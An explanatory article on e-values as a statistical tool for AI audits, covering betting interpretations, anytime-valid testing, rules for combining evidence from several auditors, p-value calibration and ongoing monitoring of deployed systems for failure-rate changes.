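# Combining Statistical Evidence from Independent AI Audits with E-values

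## What is an e-value, and why might AI auditors use one?

An e-value is a nonnegative number that measures the evidence in a set of data against a hypothesis, with larger values meaning stronger evidence. By definition, it averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians settled on the name in 2020, though much of the mathematics is older. AI auditors might use e-values because some kinds of e-value keep their error guarantee even when auditors stop early or test for longer than planned. Auditors can also combine e-values from separate audits into one by multiplying or averaging them, under conditions that depend on how the audits relate to each other.

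In the simplest statistical AI audit, the auditor draws prompts at random from a defined pool, sends them to the system and scores each answer as a pass or a failure. A failure might be a wrong answer or a harmful instruction that the system should have refused to give. A standard or contract limits the failure rate to, say, 5%, and the auditor checks whether the results are compatible with that limit. The limit applies to the whole pool, but the auditor tests only a sample of, say, 200 prompts, whose failure rate may by chance be higher or lower than the pool's.

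### Ordinary tests and early looks

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to refute, here "this system fails on at most 5% of prompts". The false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which here means accusing a compliant system. The auditor sets the maximum allowed rate, α, in advance. A common choice for α is also 5%, but it is unrelated to the 5% limit on failures. Power is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false, which here means catching a system that exceeds the limit.

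The usual tool for such a test is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose 16 of 200 prompts produce failures. A system that fails on exactly 5% of the pool would show 16 or more failures in 4.4% of such audits, so the p-value is 0.044, and an auditor working at α = 5% rejects the null hypothesis.

That calculation assumes that the auditor planned to test exactly 200 prompts and look at the results once. Suppose the auditor also checks after 100 prompts, and stops and rejects the system if there are 10 or more failures, the smallest count with a p-value below 0.05. The false-alarm rate is 2.8% for the look at 100 prompts alone and 4.4% for the look at 200 alone, both below 5%. But the chance of a false alarm at one or more of the looks is 5.9%, and further looks increase it. An auditor who checks after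 every prompt and never runs out of prompts will eventually reject every system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit.

The same data can even have two p-values, depending on when the experimenter planned to stop. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in their textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give the example of eight coin tosses with seven heads, ending with five in a row. The p-value against a fair coin is 0.035 if the experimenter planned eight tosses, but 0.078 if the plan was to toss until five heads came up in a row. Someone who receives the data without the plan can't tell which p-value is right, and the experimenter may never have had a plan.

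*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for auditing how well vision-language models read price charts, points out that every query through a paid interface costs money. Evaluators routinely stop early because the budget has run out, the provider has withdrawn the model or the interim results look clear enough. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, make the same point about benchmark scores. An ordinary confidence interval for a model's accuracy has its stated coverage only if the number of questions is chosen beforehand, and may lose it if the evaluator stops once the interval looks narrow enough.

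### A bet against the system

Formally, a statistic E is an e-value for a null hypothesis if E ≥ 0 and its expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. (Textbooks call the statistic an e-variable and keep "e-value" for the number it takes on the actual data.)

An e-value can be read as the payout of a bet against the null hypothesis. The auditor pays one dollar for a contract that returns E dollars once the results are in. If the null hypothesis is true, the contract is worth at most a dollar on average, so anyone who believes the null hypothesis should be willing to sell it. An auditor who turns one dollar into 20 has either been lucky or bet against a false claim. The terms of the contract must be fixed before the results arrive. Ramdas and Wang use this requirement to explain why the reciprocal of a p-value can't substitute for an e-value, because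 it corresponds to the payout from the best bet in hindsight, which nobody could have bought beforehand.

In the audit above, suppose the auditor bets that the failure rate is 10%. A failure has probability 0.10 under the bet and 0.05 at the limit, so each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 0.10/0.05 = 2. A pass has probabilities 0.90 and 0.95, so each pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. These multipliers are the betting factors. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average factor on one prompt is

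0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1,

and the bet is fair.

The null hypothesis also covers every rate below 5%, so the average factor must not exceed 1 at those rates either. At a true failure rate r, the average factor is 2r + (1 − r)(0.90/0.95). This rises with r and reaches 1 only at r = 5%; at 3% it is 0.979. The auditor therefore loses money on average when the system is safer than the limit requires, and the expected value never exceeds 1 under the null hypothesis. When prompts are drawn independently, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, so the bound holds for the whole audit. Ramdas and Wang prove this more generally for any family of distributions in which larger observations always favour the higher rate.

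With 16 failures and 184 passes, the dollar becomes

2¹⁶ × (0.90/0.95)¹⁸⁴ ≈ 3.1.

The order of the results makes no difference to this final figure. Other failure counts in 200 prompts would have given the following.

| Failures in 200 prompts | E-value (bet on 10%) | P-value (200 prompts planned, one look) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.55 |
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 0.044 |
| 19 | 29 | 0.006 |
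| 20 | 62 | 0.003 |

### Why the threshold is 1/α

An auditor who wants a yes-or-no decision rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The justification is Markov's inequality. If a nonnegative quantity reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those occasions alone would lift its average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, and an e-value's average under the null hypothesis cannot exceed 1. In symbols, the indicator of the event αE ≥ 1 is never larger than αE itself, so taking expected values gives

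P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (expected value of E) ≤ α.

By this rule the auditor would need 19 failures to reject, so the 16 observed are not enough, although the ordinary test rejects on the same data. The rule is very conservative for a single audit of fixed size. A system with a failure rate of exactly 5% shows 19 or more failures in only 0.6% of audits, well below the permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. An auditor who commits to 200 prompts and one look could lower the e-value threshold to 3.1 and keep the false-alarm rate at 4.4%, but this is equivalent to the ordinary test. Ramdas and Wang acknowledge this limitation and say that p-values may be the better choice in rigid settings of this kind.

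In return for the extra strictness, the auditor can stop at any time. The auditor's money after each prompt, M₁, M₂ and so on, is the running product of the betting factors. Each factor has expected value at most 1 given all earlier results, which makes the factors "sequential e-values". Their running product is an e-process, meaning a running sequence of evidence that is an e-value whenever the auditor stops, even if the data determine when. This follows from a theorem about gambling. If no round of a game favours the player, and the player's money can never fall below zero, then no rule for quitting can make the game favour the player. The rule may use only what the player knows at the time, a record that probability theorists call the filtration.

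Now take the rule "quit the first time the money reaches 1/α" and apply Markov's inequality to the amount in hand. The result is Ville's inequality, which Ramdas and Wang (2024), in an earlier version of *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, state for every e-process. If the null hypothesis is true,

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

A test with this property is anytime-valid, meaning that its error guarantee holds however often the auditor inspects the data and whenever collection stops. In the example, the money can first reach 20 only on a failure, which doubles it, so it is then between 20 and 40. If the system's failure rate is exactly 5%, the game is fair and the money averages 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is between 1/40 and 1/20. An auditor who keeps checking without a fixed end therefore uses at least half of the 5% error allowance.

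Early stopping can also change the verdict. If eight of the 16 failures had come in the first 50 prompts, the running product would have been 26 at that point, and the auditor could have stopped and rejected. An auditor who continued to 200 prompts may still reject, because the running product did cross 20. But the auditor must report the final e-value as 3.1, not 26, because an e-value isn't valid if the auditor picks the peak after seeing the results.

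How long such an audit takes depends on the true failure rate and on the bet. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of observations a likelihood ratio needs to reach a threshold when its bet is correct. This is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average logarithmic growth per observation, plus a smaller term. If the system really fails on 10% of prompts, the growth is about 0.021 per prompt, and reaching the threshold of 20 takes roughly 145 prompts. At a true rate of 8%, the growth falls to 0.006, and reaching the same threshold takes over 500. Below about 7.2%, the e-value from a bet on 10% tends to shrink, even if the system still exceeds its limit.

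A poorly chosen bet therefore reduces power but doesn't weaken the guarantee. A bet on 8% would have finished the 200 prompts at 5.0, the highest final e-value of any fixed bet on a failure rate. The final e-value would therefore have fallen short of 20 whatever rate the auditor had picked, even if an early run of failures had carried the running product past 20. Since nobody knows the rate in advance, practitioners spread the money over several bets or adjust the bet as results come in, using only earlier prompts to set the next one. In a simulation with normally distributed data, Ramdas and Wang found that the e-values from both approaches eventually grew about as fast as those from a bet on the true value.

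Hsu and Shekhar use the same method to estimate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They run a separate bet against every candidate accuracy and discard the candidates whose product has reached 1/α. The remaining candidates form a confidence sequence, a range that the evaluator can inspect after every question and that contains the true accuracy at all times with probability at least 1 − α.

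All of this depends on the conditional average of each factor, which related prompts can distort. If 20 prompts are rewordings of one question, a system that fails the first will probably fail the rest, and doubling the money 20 times would count one weakness 20 times. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* deals with this by betting on the scores of whole independent episodes when the items within an episode depend on each other.

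### Reading the number

Statisticians disagree about how to interpret an e-value such as 3.1 when nobody has set a threshold. Ramdas and Wang suggest a scale that Harold Jeffreys devised for likelihood ratios, on which values from 1 to 3.16 are worth "no more than a bare mention", values from 3.16 to 10 are "substantial" and values above 100 are "decisive". They liken "substantial" to a p-value below 0.05. Koning (2026) objects in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* that an e-value of e is a rejection at level 1/e, so 3.16 is a rejection at level 0.316, well above 0.05. Koning's reading is safer for an auditor who has to defend an error rate, because it follows from the definition, while Jeffreys's scale is a convention that does not give an error rate.

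They also disagree about e-values below 1. The textbook's scale labels them as support for the null hypothesis. Koning warns against this, and the worked audit shows why. A system with a true failure rate of 6% would typically show 12 failures in 200 prompts, for an e-value of 0.16, yet it would still be over the limit. The low e-value means that the bet on 10% did badly, not that the system is within the limit.

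The same 200 prompts can yield different e-values under different bets. Before the test, an auditor could have bought a contract that pays 20 dollars on 16 or more failures and nothing otherwise. Its expected value at the limit is 20 × 0.044 = 0.89, so it is a legitimate e-value, and on these data it would have paid 20. With 15 failures it would have paid zero, leaving nothing to stake on further prompts. Koning considers this all-or-nothing bet appropriate when a decision has to follow one batch of data, and finds bets that maximise long-run growth attractive when data keep arriving. A reported e-value therefore means little unless the auditor also shows which bet produced it and that the bet was chosen before the results were known.

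A more dangerous mistake is to read an e-value of 20 as a 95% probability that the system is faulty. The guarantee is that at most one in 20 compliant systems will ever reach an e-value of 20. The share of systems reaching 20 that are faulty depends on how common faults were to begin with. Suppose, for simplicity, that every system fails on either exactly 5% or exactly 10% of prompts. The e-value from the bet on 10% is then the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data at 10% divided by their probability at 5%, and Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds of a fault by this ratio. If one system in 100 is faulty, an e-value of 20 raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 17%. If one in ten is faulty, the probability becomes 69%. It is 95% only if the auditor started at even odds.

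When only those two rates are possible, the e-value is also a Bayes factor, the number by which data multiply the odds between two hypotheses. Whenever the null hypothesis is a single distribution, every e-value that cannot be improved is a likelihood ratio against some alternative. But when the null hypothesis covers many rates, a Bayes factor may not be an e-value. For example, a Bayesian might spread belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 5%, which makes the average chance of failure on one prompt 2.5%. Against a 10% alternative, a failure then counts as 0.10/0.025 = 4 and a pass as 0.90/0.975 ≈ 0.923. For a compliant system that fails exactly 5% of the time, the average factor is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.923 ≈ 1.08. Because this exceeds 1, the Bayes factor is not an e-value, and the 1/α rule does not protect the compliant system from a false alarm.

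### Where the idea came from

Ramdas and Wang trace the idea to Jean Ville, who in 1939 made martingales, the mathematical form of a fair game, central to probability theory. He was arguing against a rival theory of probability, not developing statistical tests. Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in 1945 with a test that follows a likelihood ratio until it crosses an upper or a lower boundary. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) observes that removing the lower boundary, at which Wald's test accepts the null hypothesis, gives the anytime-valid test on likelihood ratios. The modern revival came in 2019, when Glenn Shafer argued that scientists should report evidence as the outcome of a bet, Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang worked out how to merge e-values and convert them to and from p-values, and Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen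 proposed e-values for meta-analyses to which new studies keep being added. These groups used different names for the same object until a video call in 2020, when Vovk, Shafer, Grünwald, Ramdas and Wang agreed on "e-value". The name was already in use for unrelated quantities in genetic sequence searches and in epidemiology, where an "E-value" is used to gauge hidden confounding.

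## When can evidence from separate auditors be multiplied, and when only averaged?

Suppose three auditors test the same system against the null hypothesis that its failure rate is at most 5%, and all three make the earlier bet on a rate of 10%. The first finds 16 failures in 200 prompts, as before, the second finds 13 in 150, and the third finds 8 in 100. Their e-values are about 3.1, 5.0 and 1.8. None reaches 20, so no auditor can reject the null hypothesis alone at α = 5%.

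The product of the three e-values is about 27.6, above the threshold of 20, but their mean is about 3.3. The verdict therefore depends on whether the auditors may multiply their e-values or only average them, which depends on how their audits relate to each other.

### The two rules

Write 𝔼[X] for the expected value of X when the null hypothesis is true. If two e-values E₁ and E₂ are independent, then

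𝔼[E₁ × E₂] = 𝔼[E₁] × 𝔼[E₂]
≤ 1 × 1 = 1,

so their product is an e-value. This is the product rule. For the averaging rule, fix in advance two nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. Then

𝔼[w₁E₁ + w₂E₂] = w₁𝔼[E₁] + w₂𝔼[E₂]
≤ w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Only the first proof uses independence. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent, so the averaging rule works under any dependence. Both proofs extend to any number of auditors.

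Because the three auditors placed the same bet, the product of their e-values equals the e-value one auditor would have obtained from all 450 prompts, with 37 failures, which is 2³⁷ × (0.90/0.95)⁴¹³ ≈ 27.6. The mean of their e-values is the payoff from splitting one dollar equally among the three auditors, without staking the winnings from one on another.

### What happens when auditors reuse prompts

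Suppose two auditors each place a bet that, if the null hypothesis is true, pays 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise. They use the same prompts and the system answers the same way both times, so they win or lose together. The product of their payoffs is 400 with probability 1/20, which gives it an expected value of 20 instead of 1. If the bets were independent, both would win with probability only 1/400. Anyone who takes the 400 to be a result that a compliant system produces at most once in 400 audits is therefore wrong by a factor of 20. The mean of the two payoffs is 20 with probability 1/20, so its expected value is still 1.

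In this example, a test at the threshold of 20 happens to keep its 5% false-alarm rate, because the product reaches 20 exactly as often as a single bet does. With smaller payouts, double counting can raise that rate. If a bet pays 5 with probability 1/5, counting it twice gives a product of 25 with probability 1/5, so the false-alarm rate is 20%.

The same thing can happen with ordinary audits. If all three auditors had run the first auditor's 200 prompts and recorded the same 16 failures, the product of their e-values would be 3.13³ ≈ 31. They would reject the system even though the second and third audits added no evidence.

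### Why nothing beats averaging under unknown dependence

Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, proved that if a symmetric rule for combining auditors' results is valid without assuming independence, then whenever it returns more than 1, the mean is at least as large. A rule is symmetric if swapping the auditors' results leaves its answer unchanged.

If a symmetric rule must be valid however the auditors' results depend on each other, it can't combine e-values of 3.1, 5.0 and 1.8 into more than their mean, 3.3. Suppose it returned 20. Imagine three auditors whose results, under the null hypothesis, are these same numbers in random order with probability 1/3.3, and three zeros otherwise. Each auditor's expected value is 3.3 × 1/3.3 = 1, so each has a valid e-value. But the rule would return 20 with probability 1/3.3, so its expected value would be at least 6, above the limit of 1 for a valid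 e-value. The same contradiction arises for any output above 3.3.

An alternative to the plain mean is to hold back a share λ of the dollar and bet the rest, which gives λ + (1 − λ) × mean. Vovk and Wang show that for any symmetric rule, there is a λ for which this rule always does at least as well. Holding money back beats the plain mean only when the mean is below 1, and in that case there is no evidence against the system.

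Wang (2024), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, extended the result to rules that treat auditors unequally. A rule is admissible if no other valid rule gives at least as much for every set of results and more for some. Wang proved that the admissible rules are exactly the weighted averages of the e-values and the constant 1. In other words, for every valid rule F there are nonnegative weights, adding up to at most 1, such that

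F(e₁, …, e_K) ≤ 1 + w₁(e₁ − 1) + … + w_K(e_K − 1).

Wang's proof relies on optimal transport, a theory that can find the worst case over all the ways of linking several distributions. *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions* (Clerico, 2025) replaces it with a much shorter argument, which also covers odd rules under which a larger e-value can lower the result. If a finite list of possible outcomes for the auditors has probabilities that make each auditor's average exactly 1, the outcomes are valid e-values, so the average of F over the list can't exceed 1. If F is pictured as a surface, we can lay the lowest possible concave roof over it. Where every e-value equals 1, the roof's height is one of these averages, or a limit of them, so it is at most 1. Because the roof is concave, a flat sheet that has height 1 at that point can lie above all of it, and the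 equation of this sheet is the right-hand side of the inequality.

Auditors can still choose unequal weights, for example in proportion to the number of prompts. Weights of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 would give 3.4 in the example. But they must choose the weights before they see the results. Putting all the weight on the second audit after seeing its e-value of 5.0 would mean reporting the largest of the three e-values, which is generally not itself an e-value.

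The theorem also caps the combined e-value, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Without an assumption about dependence, no valid rule can combine these three audits into an e-value above 5.0. Averaging protects the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't let moderate evidence accumulate into strong evidence. Ten audits with an e-value of 5 each would still average 5.

### When the product is strongest

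Vovk and Wang proved that when independent e-values are all at least 1, no valid rule for combining them gives more than their product. For example, suppose three independent all-or-nothing bets pay 3.1, 5.0 and 1.8 with probabilities 1/3.1, 1/5.0 and 1/1.8. The probability that all three pay is 1/27.9. A rule that returned more than 27.9 when all three paid would have an expected value above 1, even if it returned nothing otherwise.

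The product loses this advantage once an e-value falls below 1. Suppose a fourth auditor finds 5 failures in 100 prompts, a rate exactly at the limit. The bet on a 10% failure rate then gives an e-value of 0.19, which lowers the product from 27.6 for three audits to 5.2 for four.

The auditors may not leave out the fourth result just because it is inconvenient. Ramdas and Wang stress that once someone has decided to run an experiment, its e-value must be included in the total. They also point out that a single e-value of zero reduces the accumulated evidence to zero, and no later success can restore it. The participants can agree beforehand on bets whose e-values are never zero. Or they can multiply by (1 + E)/2 instead of E, so that no audit can reduce the existing evidence by more than half.

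### Auditors who have seen earlier results

The product rule needs less than independence. It is enough that the auditors' e-values are sequential, like the betting factors within a single audit, so that each averages at most 1 given the earlier results. For two auditors,

𝔼[E₁ × E₂] = 𝔼[E₁ × 𝔼[E₂ given E₁]]
≤ 𝔼[E₁] ≤ 1.

The second auditor may therefore read the first auditor's results before designing the test. In the example, the first audit finds a failure rate of 8%, so the second auditor might bet on 8% instead of 10%. Each failure then multiplies the money by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, and each pass multiplies it by 0.92/0.95. The second audit yields 5.6 instead of 5.0. If the third auditor also bets on 8%, that audit yields 2.2 instead of 1.8, and the product rises from 27.6 to 39.

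The second auditor may also decide how many prompts to test, or whether to test at all, but the bet must be fair under the same null hypothesis. If the first auditor's failures cluster in medical questions, the second can't simply test only medical prompts and multiply the two e-values. A system can fail on 15% of medical questions and still fail on fewer than 5% of the whole pool, so such a test could produce false evidence against a compliant system.

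Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, used a simulation to show how bettors gain from learning between bets. They drew 500 observations from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and tested the null hypothesis that the mean was 0. With enough data, bettors who updated their guess of the mean from earlier observations overtook both a bettor who kept a wrong guess of 0.1 and one who guessed at random. Updating makes the e-values dependent, but they remain sequential.

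The same paper describes every useful way to combine sequential e-values. The combiner starts with one dollar and, before seeing each new e-value E, chooses what fraction λ of the current money to stake on it, possibly using earlier results. The money is then multiplied by 1 − λ + λE. Vovk and Wang proved that for any valid rule, some such betting strategy always does at least as well. The combiner gets the product by staking everything each time, and the mean by staking amounts that add up to one dollar over the whole series. With any of these strategies, the combiner can stop after any audit and report the current money as an e-value.

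When the e-values are fully independent, the combiner can also choose their order. Vovk and Wang compare e-values to face-down cards. If the e-values are sequential, the combiner must turn the cards over in the order in which the auditors worked. If they are independent, the combiner can use the cards already turned over to choose both the next card and how much to stake on it.

### Rules between the mean and the product

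The averaging rule wastes evidence from independent audits, while the product rule gives one poor result great influence. U-statistics lie between them. A U-statistic multiplies the e-values within every possible group of n auditors, then averages these products. With n = 1 this is the mean, and with n equal to the number of auditors it is the product. Vovk and Wang showed that all of these are valid for independent or sequential e-values. Any mixture of them with weights fixed in advance, such as half the mean plus half the product, is also valid.

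| Rule | Three audits | With the fourth audit (e-value 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Average of products of two | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Average of products of three | 27.6 | 8.3 |
| Product of all four | – | 5.2 |

With the fourth audit included, the average over groups of three does best, because one of its four groups leaves out the weak result. For sequential e-values, however, the auditors must name the rule beforehand and cannot choose that row after seeing the table.

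Ming, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Optimized combination of independent or simultaneous e-values*, found a condition under which the choice can be made afterwards. They call e-values simultaneous if each has expected value at most 1 given all the others, not just the earlier ones. Their example is several laboratories testing a hypothesis at the same time, each with an e-value that is valid whatever the others find. All independent e-values are simultaneous, and all simultaneous e-values are sequential.

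Simultaneous e-values can be dependent if they share a common influence. Suppose a provider has several versions of a model in service, and all three auditors happen to get the same one. Their failure counts will tend to be high together or low together. The e-values are still simultaneous if the audits are independent once the version is known and every version meets the 5% limit, not just the average across versions.

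For simultaneous e-values, Ming and colleagues proved that the largest of the U-statistics reaches 1/α with probability at most α under the null hypothesis. The auditors can therefore compute every row of the table and compare the highest number with 20. They can use that number only to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Picking the largest raises its expected value above 1, so it is generally not an e-value, and later auditors can't multiply their results into it.

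One counterexample for sequential e-values uses two auditors. The first places a bet that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. If it pays 2, the second auditor doesn't bet and reports 1, so the product is 2. If it pays 0, the second places a bet that pays 8 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, and a win makes the mean 4. Someone who always picks whichever rule gives the larger result therefore reaches at least 2 with probability 9/16, although the guarantee would allow at most 1/2. This happens because the second auditor bets only after the first result is 0, when the product must be 0 but the mean can still be large.

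### What makes audits dependent

Audits of the same system can be independent. The null hypothesis concerns the system's failure rate, which is a fixed number. Each audit's result varies with the prompts drawn and any randomness in the system's answers. If auditors draw prompts separately from a large pool, without coordinating, their results are independent even if the system fails often.

Auditors' results can be dependent when they share a source of randomness. The most obvious case is a shared set of prompts, but a shared random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, can have the same effect without anyone noticing. Two auditors who run the same sampling code with the same seed on the same pool will select identical prompts. If they also fix the same seed for the audited system's random choices, they may get identical answers.

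When two auditors' prompts partly overlap, the shared prompts can be left out of one e-value if the auditors publish results for each prompt. Suppose the second auditor took 50 prompts from the first auditor's list and drew 100 new ones. An e-value from the 100 new prompts alone can be multiplied with the first auditor's. If the records don't separate the new prompts from the shared ones, averaging the two auditors' e-values is the safe choice.

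*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* and *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) both extend the product rule to negatively dependent e-values. Roughly, this means that the e-values are all high together no more often than independent ones would be. Auditors who randomly divide a fixed list of prompts among themselves produce e-values of this kind, because a failing prompt that goes to one auditor can't go to another. The product can be invalid when e-values tend to be high together.

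Shared bias is a different problem from dependence. Suppose three auditors draw separate prompts but use the same automatic grader, which marks some acceptable answers as failures. Their e-values can be independent and still all be too high, because the grader's errors raise each one's expected value above 1. Averaging doesn't fix this, because the proof that averaging works requires each e-value to be valid on its own.

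### Audits that report only a p-value

An auditor who reports only a p-value can still contribute to the total. A calibrator is a decreasing function that turns any valid p-value into an e-value. Vovk and Wang give the exact requirement, which is that the area under the function between 0 and 1 is at most 1. A convenient choice is

e = 0.5/√p,

for which the area is exactly 1. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a p-value of 0.05 becomes 2.2. To reach 20 by this route, an audit needs a p-value of 0.000625.

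The formula belongs to a family, κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. The best κ for p = 0.01 would give an e-value of 8.0, but an auditor would have to choose it after seeing the p-value, which makes the result invalid. An e-value e above 1 can always be converted to a valid p-value of 1/e. Converting a p-value to an e-value and back makes the evidence much weaker, since p = 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5 and then a p-value of 0.2.

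In the three-auditor example, suppose the first auditor had published only the p-value of 0.044. Calibrating it gives an e-value of 2.4, compared with 3.1 from the full results, so the product falls from 27.6 to about 21, still just above 20. Calibration can't repair an invalid p-value, such as one from an auditor who stopped testing when the p-value looked small.

If all three audits report p-values, the classical alternative is Ronald Fisher's 1932 method, which multiplies the p-values and compares −2 ln(p₁ × … × p_K) with a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. The second and third audits have p-values of 0.039 and 0.128, and Fisher's method combines the three into about 0.01. The product of the e-values guarantees only a p-value of 1/27.6, or 0.036. Fisher's method therefore gives the stronger result for three independent audits with sizes fixed in advance. But it produces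 a p-value, which calibration converts to an e-value of only about 5.

Vovk and Wang compared multiplying e-values with Fisher's method of combining p-values on up to 10,000 simulated observations from a normal distribution whose mean was slightly below the null value of zero. The product of e-values was smaller than the reciprocal of Fisher's p-value for roughly the first 2,000 observations, then caught up. The product stayed above the largest e-value that their family of calibrators could produce from Fisher's p-value, even with κ chosen in hindsight.

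Fisher's method also assumes that the number of audits was fixed in advance. Suppose a regulator rejects a system if the first auditor's p-value is at most 0.05, and otherwise commissions a second audit and applies Fisher's method to both. If p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, the first step alone has a 5% false-alarm rate. The second adds 0.0087 × ln 20, or 2.6 percentage points, for a total of 7.6%. Ramdas and Wang illustrate the general problem with a country that runs a drug trial only because another country's results looked promising. The patients are different, but the second p-value would not exist if the first had been discouraging, so the standard methods for independent p-values don't apply. With e-values, the regulator could compare the first result with 20, commission a second audit if necessary and compare the product with 20 again, and the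 false-alarm rate would stay at or below 5%.

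## How does evidence carry over between monitoring periods and between auditors who see different data?

Auditors may test a deployed system every month with no set end date. Suppose that each month an auditor draws 100 fresh prompts and bets on a failure rate of 10% against the 5% limit, as before. The auditor starts the first month with one dollar and each later month with the money remaining from the month before.

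| Month | Failures in 100 prompts | E-value for the month | Money at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.84 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 11 | 16.7 | 24.7 |

No single month's e-value reaches 20, but the running total does in the third month. The auditor can then reject the null hypothesis that the failure rate was at most 5% in every month, assuming the provider did not swap the model during those months.

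The auditor doesn't have to decide in advance how many months to monitor. The monthly e-values are sequential, so their running product is an e-process, and the auditor doesn't have to divide an error allowance among the months. In *Safe Testing*, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) called this freedom to run a new test because of earlier results "optional continuation".

Ramdas and Wang contrast e-values with an ordinary test of whether a coin is fair. The test is planned for 280 tosses and rejects fairness at 154 heads or more. A scientist who counts 153 has used up the 5% error allowance and can't validly reject fairness by tossing more. A scientist who had bet on a 60% chance of heads could toss the coin another 50 times and multiply the e-values from the two rounds. But 153 heads give that bet an e-value of 0.64, so the new tosses would need an e-value of about 31 to bring the product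 to 20.

### When a fault appears late

The same arithmetic hurts an auditor whose system goes wrong after a long compliant stretch. If the system fails on exactly 5% of the first 500 prompts, the 25 failures and 475 passes leave

2²⁵ × (0.90/0.95)⁴⁷⁵ ≈ 0.0002

of the original dollar. Suppose the failure rate then rises to 10%. The bet is now correct, and the money typically grows by about 2% per prompt, but it has to climb from 0.0002 to 20. That takes about 550 prompts, against about 145 from a fresh dollar. The safer the system was, the longer the wait. After 500 prompts at a failure rate of 3%, it would be over 900.

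Starting again with one dollar every month would remove the delay, but it would also lose the guarantee, because each month would add a new false alarm risk of up to 5%. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 46%.

### Spreading one dollar over many starting dates

The auditor can instead divide a single dollar among bets that start in different months. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses one such division to monitor deployed prediction models. Applied to months, it puts 1/(k(k + 1)) of the dollar on the bet that starts in month k, so the first three bets get 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The fractions for all months add up to 1.

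The auditor doesn't need to track the bets separately. If E_k is the e-value for month k and M_k is the total money in all bets that have started, then M₀ = 0 and

M_k = E_k × (M_{k−1} + 1/(k(k + 1))).

Each month the auditor adds the new stake to the pot and multiplies the total by that month's e-value. After month k, 1/(k + 1) of the original dollar is still in reserve. The pot and the reserve together start at one dollar, and if the null hypothesis is true, no month's bet increases their expected sum. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the sum ever reaches 20 dollars to at most 5%. The same limit applies to the pot, since it is smaller than the sum.

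A bet that starts late has a smaller stake, so it must grow more. If the fault begins in month 6, the bet that starts that month has a stake of 1/42 and must multiply by 20 × 42 = 840 to reach 20 on its own. This takes about 325 prompts, or about 310 when the other bets in the pot are included.

Farran allows a new bet to start at every observation rather than every month. A bet starting at prompt 501 would then have to multiply its stake by about five million, which takes longer than recovering from 0.0002. An auditor who expects faults to begin at particular moments, such as software updates, does better to reserve the stakes for bets that start then.

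Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The monitor checked for changes in how well a neural network's stated uncertainty matched its errors. Its detection rates were competitive with the best of seven standard detectors, but it was much slower when the change affected only part of the input space. Farran estimates the date of the change separately, because an alarm in month 8 doesn't mean the fault began then.

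### A lifetime guarantee or a limit on alarm frequency

A more generous scheme adds a whole new dollar every month:

M_k = E_k × (M_{k−1} + 1).

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s. The money is no longer an e-process, because its expected value under the null hypothesis can rise by a dollar a month. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) named such a process an e-detector, meaning that under the null, whenever the auditor stops, its expected value is at most the expected number of months so far. If the auditor raises an alarm when the money reaches $20, the money at the alarm is at least $20, so the expected number of months before a false alarm is at least 20.

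The table compares the three schemes for a system that fails on exactly 5% of prompts before the fault and 10% after it. It assumes typical growth and an alarm threshold of 20.

| Scheme | Prompts to alarm, fault after 5 months | Prompts to alarm, fault after 50 months | Protection against false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | 550 | 4,200 | At most 5% chance, ever |
| One dollar spread over monthly starts | 310 | 510 | At most 5% chance, ever |
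| A new dollar every month | 130 | 130 | At least 20 months on average |

The middle row illustrates a general drawback of the lifetime guarantee. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) compared weighted and unweighted sums of the same bets and found that the guarantee delays detection by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the fault's date.

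The protections in the last column are very different. A limit on the average time to a false alarm does not rule out an eventual false alarm, and a compliant system monitored for long enough may be certain to get one. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, also points out that an average can hide early alarms. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm in month 1 half the time, and otherwise in month 39, averages 20 months to a false alarm.

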